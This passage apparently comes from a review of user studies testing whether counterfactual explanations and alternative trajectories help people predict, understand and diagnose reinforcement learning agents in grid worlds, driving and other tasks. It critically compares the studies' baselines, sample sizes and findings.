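The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tries to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy, much as in the Pacman study by Huber and colleagues.

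Towers and colleagues did not test altered states, and their percentages aren't comparable with the 55% for GANterfactual-RL, because their participants chose among four goals after seeing a single moment. Their best explanation, a video of a similar situation, is still a serious alternative to altered states. The video comes from recorded play, so it contains no artefacts or impossible screens, and it shows several moves in a row. Researchers have so far compared altered states mainly with one another, with isolated real screens or with no explanation.

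## Do alternative trajectories help people predict an agent?

Experiments have given mixed results on whether alternative trajectories help people predict an agent. Trajectories should help more than altered states, because they show how the agent acts over several steps and where this leads, rather than a single moment. Some experiments found large gains, but mostly over comparison groups that lacked a fact needed to answer correctly.

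### Scores far below chance

In 2021, Frost and colleagues tested whether videos of an agent starting from unfamiliar places help people predict what it will do there. Their agent had learned to reach a goal from the top left of four connected rooms, and it usually failed when it started in the top right. Online workers watched ten videos of the agent. One group saw ordinary runs chosen at random. Another saw runs containing the moments when the agent's confidence in its action was highest. A third saw runs that started from the varied places the exploring policy had taken the agent to.

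Everyone then saw the agent in the top right room and tried to pick its true continuation from three clips, ten times. One wrong clip showed a policy that always reaches the goal from there, and the other showed one that fails in a visibly different way. In a separate task, people predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from each of the four rooms.

| Videos | Picked the true continuation | People | Predicted success or failure | People |
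|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Runs with the surest moments | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Runs from varied places | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |
| Guessing | 33% | | 50% | |

On the first task, the group that saw varied places did significantly better than the other two. On the second, no difference was significant.

Ten people guessing on ten questions each would get about 33 of 100 right. This group got only 4 right, so they were following a rule, probably that the agent reaches its goal. The videos they saw were accurate records of the agent, but the selection misled them because every video began in the top left room, where the rule holds. They then chose the clip of the successful policy almost every time. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

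The third group may have averaged 36% without guessing. The average would be the same if about a third of the answers came from people who had noticed the agent failing in the top right room, while everyone else chose the successful clip. Ten runs spread evenly over four rooms would include only two or three from the room in the test, so the failures were easy to overlook. Individual scores could distinguish this split from guessing, but Frost and colleagues published only averages.

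On the second task, 50% is too low a baseline. Frost and colleagues used two agents that each succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have scored 75%, higher than any group did.

People can also do worse than chance without seeing any examples, if an agent behaves unlike a person. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) asked 163 online workers what a car in a valley would do next. The car is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Only one of the 33 people who received no explanation predicted the right action, whereas about 11 would have been right if they had all guessed at random among the car's three actions.

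Other participants saw a graph that groups similar situations, describes each group in words and uses arrows to show the agent's actions. They predicted 87% of the actions correctly, compared with 28% and 47% for people who saw graphs made by two older methods. But the new graph contains the answer, and the researchers told participants which group the car's situation belonged to before asking about its action. The result shows that people can read the graph, but not whether they could predict the car's actions without it.

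### What does the driver care about?

Amitai and colleagues (2023) tested COViz by asking participants about agents' preferences. COViz shows where an agent would have ended up after its second-best action. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway, with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants saw four situations per agent and then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. Participants could look back at the explanations while answering.

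The first study recruited 147 people and kept 115, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. In the second study, 49 people saw a different kind of explanation for each agent.

| Explanation | First study | People | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video summary alone | 31% | 27 | not tested |
| Alternative trajectories | 42% | 30 | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 31 | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 27 | 63% |

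Combining trajectories with reward decomposition was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study doesn't have this problem. Trajectories alone and reward decomposition alone did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues don't report a test comparing trajectories alone with the video summary, which would show whether trajectories help by themselves.

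It is also unclear whether 42% is better than guessing, because chance could be 33% or 50%. Amitai and colleagues compare some of their results with a coin toss, which suggests 50%. The results for the combined explanations are above both levels.

If it is 50%, the 31% for the video summary is another case of examples misleading viewers. One agent earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes. It has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so a viewer could easily mistake the lane change for its aim.

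The gain from combining the explanations may come from the extra reward bars rather than the trajectories. People with reward decomposition alone saw bars only for the action the agent chose. The combined version also had bars for the alternative action, so people could see which reward the agent would have given up even if they ignored the video. A group with both sets of bars and no video would show how much the trajectories add.

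Kim and colleagues suggest a closer combination, which compares the expected reward components of a whole alternative trajectory with those of the original.

People didn't prefer the version that helped them most. In the second study, the combination helped most, but 53% ranked it last, and one participant called it too confusing. The alternative trajectories led to the fewest correct answers, yet 57% ranked them first. In the first study, the group with only the video summary had the lowest score and gave the highest satisfaction ratings, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

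### Diagnosing a crash

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) asked whether ACTER's alternative action sequences help people find and correct an agent's mistakes. They recruited 60 people online and showed them ten crashes from the simulated highway. All participants saw which earlier action to change, but only half also saw what the car should have done instead. Everyone then looked at new crashes without explanations, identified the action to change and chose a better one. One of the ten test questions had a display error, which left nine.

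| | With the alternative action | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Chose an action that prevents the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

These percentages are consistent with 30 people per group, who found 115 and 114 of 270 faulty actions and corrected 46 and 50 of 270 crashes. A study of this size could miss a gain of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected a ten-point gain in corrections.

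Gajcin and Dusparic don't give a chance level. If people chose among the last five actions, a random guess would be right 20% of the time. If changing one action was enough to prevent the crash, randomly choosing both the action and its replacement would prevent it about 5% of the time. Both groups therefore seem to have known something useful, which could have come from the examples or from their own driving experience.

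The equal scores for finding the faulty action are unsurprising, because both groups had studied the same marked moments. Every group received explanations, so the study can't show whether ACTER's sequences are better than no explanation. The test crashes were also unusually hard, because Gajcin and Dusparic selected ones that only one alternative sequence would have prevented. In their main experiment, ACTER found an average of 2.4 such sequences per crash.

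In the kitchen study by Singh and colleagues (2025), pictures of what the agent had expected raised the share of correctly diagnosed failures from 27% to 65%. Participants had a picture for each failure they were diagnosing, and one of the four snapshots always showed the moment when the agent left the best route. Participants in ACTER's study instead had to apply what they had learned from ten old crashes to new ones, with the other cars in different places.

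An explanation can identify the cause of one failure without teaching people anything that applies to other failures. To test whether the kitchen pictures teach something more general, one could show people a new kitchen without pictures and ask how the agent would behave in it. Each picture also shows only a single state, so the pictures' success is weak evidence about trajectories.

### When one rule is enough

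Knowledge carries over more easily when a single rule covers every case, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues built their study around such a rule. An agent has to reach a green square in a grid with other coloured shapes, some of which end the run with a penalty. The 81 participants, recruited online, predicted whether the agent would go up or down without knowing which shapes carried the penalty.

In the first round, the program waited for each person's prediction and then chose the dangerous shape so that the prediction would be wrong. It kept the same dangerous shape for the next two rounds, which were the only ones that counted. After each round, people saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

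| Explanation | People | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanations | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Heat map of expected rewards | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Average Q-values of both routes | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Experiential Explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the heat map or the Q-values. Even the significant result is fragile. Based on the group sizes implied by the percentages, 18 of 21 people answered correctly with Experiential Explanations, compared with 11 of 20 with no explanation. If one more person in the first group had made a mistake, p would have been about 0.07.

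Experiential Explanations named the dangerous object, which the heat map and Q-values did not, and this advantage has little to do with trajectories. In a typical explanation, the other route passes through regions influenced by "dangerous blue obstacles", which gives people the one fact they need for the later rounds. In their written reasons, 71% of the people with Experiential Explanations relied on the kinds of information their explanation contained, compared with 21% for the heat map and 28% for the Q-values. Telling people that the agent loses a point on blue squares might have worked just as well, without a simulated alternative.

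A richer world would be a better test, because one sentence can't sum up an agent's priorities in it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also generated explanations for an agent that crafts tools and digs for a diamond, using 15 separate predictors for its sources of reward. They automatically compared the predictors with the agent's own estimates and found an average error of about 3% over nine runs. They don't report testing these explanations with people.

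Gajcin asked people to predict an agent's moves in the grid world with the dragon, where no single rule is enough. The 90 participants were in three groups, each learning from a different kind of semifactual, a changed situation in which the agent would still not have chopped or shot. Participants studied nine examples and then predicted the agent's actions in new states.

| Semifactuals from | Correct predictions |
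|---|---|
| S-GEN, the classifier method | 68.6% |
| SGRL-Rewind | 75.0% |
| SGRL-Advance | 77.6% |

None of the differences was significant, nor were the differences in people's ratings. This is only weak evidence that the methods are equally good. Even a nine-point gap was not significant here with about 30 people per group, whereas a five-point gap was significant in the RACCER study, which had about 60 per group.

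The SGRL methods search over sequences of actions, but participants saw only the state at the end of a sequence, so the study is at best an indirect test of trajectories. Like the RACCER study, it had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether semifactuals help at all.

### Confidence without accuracy

Liu and colleagues also let people ask their own "what if" questions. In their second study, students at one university saw the graph of an agent's behaviour, which now also showed how many steps the agent needs to finish from each group of situations and how likely it is to fail. Students could put the agent into up to three new situations and see what it would do and how the numbers changed. They rated their confidence in understanding the agent from 0 to 3 at the beginning and the end.

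| | Grid world | Car in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51 | 44 |
| More confident afterwards | 15 | 21 |
| Less confident afterwards | 10 | 8 |
| No change | 26 | 15 |
| Correct number of steps | 61% | 80% |
| Correct probability of failure | 94% | 98% |
| Correct next action | 96% | 98% |

The high scores in the last two rows are not evidence that counterfactuals help. Students answered these questions with the graph in front of them, before they asked any "what if" questions, and there was no comparison group.

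The study can only show a change in confidence. According to the abstract, confidence rose for 68.2% of people, but the counts amount to 29% for the grid world and 48% for the car. In the grid world, confidence rose for 15 people and fell for 10, which could easily be chance. For the car, it rose for 21 and fell for 8, which is unlikely to be chance, but the students had spent more time with the task by then, and that may raise confidence by itself.

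The changes in confidence are harder to interpret because someone who starts at 3, the top of the scale, can only stay there or fall. In the grid world, nine of the ten people whose confidence fell had started at 3. Some of them may have realized they understood the agent less well than they had thought, which would be a useful effect of an explanation.

In the ACTER study, people who saw the alternative actions were more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.034) but corrected no more crashes than people who didn't see them. Gajcin and Dusparic call this worrying because people may rely on a system they don't understand, and they compare it with similar findings about classifiers.

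The evidence for false confidence is weak. Participants in the ACTER study also rated the alternative actions as more useful, detailed and actionable. The study compared eight ratings, and none of these differences, including the one in confidence, would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. In the COViz studies, confidence didn't differ significantly between the explanations. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study, 89% of the people who described their explanation as useful got both predictions right, so their impression was fairly accurate. But the rule in that study was simple, and people could see in each round whether they had understood it.

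### Why the results differ

Much of the variation seems to come from differences between the comparison groups. The table below compares each method with one group and shows what that group lacked.

| Study and task | Difference in correct answers | What the comparison group lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, finding the cause | +38 points | A picture of the kitchen as the agent expected it |
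| Frost and colleagues, picking the continuation | +32 points | Any view of the agent in the room used for the test |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues, two predictions | +31 points | The name of the dangerous object |
| Amitai and colleagues, trajectories added to reward bars | +19 points | The trajectories and the bars for the alternative action |
| Gajcin, SGRL-Advance against S-GEN | +9 points, not significant | A guarantee that the agent could reach the state |
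| Gajcin and Dusparic, correcting a crash | −1.5 points | The replacement action |

The largest gains come from studies in which the comparison group lacked the fact that was decisive for predicting the agent. These gains are real, since supplying a missing fact is part of an explanation's purpose, but they don't show that people needed a counterfactual to learn it. An ordinary run from the other room or a sentence about the blue squares might have worked as well. In the 2025 comparison by Towers and colleagues, ordinary training videos of similar situations did better than all the other explanations.

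The choice of situations matters too. Frost and colleagues showed every group the same number of videos, and changing only which videos a group saw raised the score from 4% to 36%. When Amitai and colleagues repeated their study with situations sampled by how often the agent met them, each kind of explanation helped in informative situations, but only the combination of explanations did better than chance in the others. Lee and colleagues' demonstrations for inferring reward weights also helped or hurt depending on the test.

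In Acrobot, a game about swinging up a jointed arm, Clifford and colleagues found that the trajectory the program selects affects whether the alternatives look worse than the agent's own choices. They saw the same pattern with their spacecraft.

Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that ACTER's participants struggled because they had to follow long chains of events, unlike people who study one altered state at a time. The other studies don't clearly support this explanation, though it is plausible. ACTER looks back only five actions on the highway, while the COViz videos covered seven steps. None of these studies varied the length while keeping the task the same. A future study could show the same crashes with one, three or five earlier actions and compare how often people correct them.

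Frost and colleagues partly blame their participants, who were untrained, had little time and brought their own assumptions. Some of those assumptions would be easy to correct before the test, for instance by explaining that an agent may fail where it has never practised. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because two other studies, by Singh and colleagues and by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, also recruited people online and found large gains. None of the studies compared their participants with experts on the same task. Developers, who know their environment and can spend hours with an agent, might learn more from crash sequences than someone who sees ten of them in a survey.

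With about 20 people per group, the six-point lead in Frost and colleagues' second task and the nine-point difference in the semifactual study could be real or due to chance. Small samples don't explain ACTER's result for corrections, where the group with more information did slightly worse.

In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues wrote that controlled user studies had shown that counterfactuals improve people's understanding of agents and support their decisions. No user study has shown that alternative trajectories support decisions. ACTER's study came closest to testing a decision, and it found no benefit. It also remains unclear whether alternative trajectories improve predictions, because no study has compared them with an equal amount of ordinary video from the same starting states. Such a study would need to have participants predict the agent's next actions in new situations, with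 the explanations hidden.
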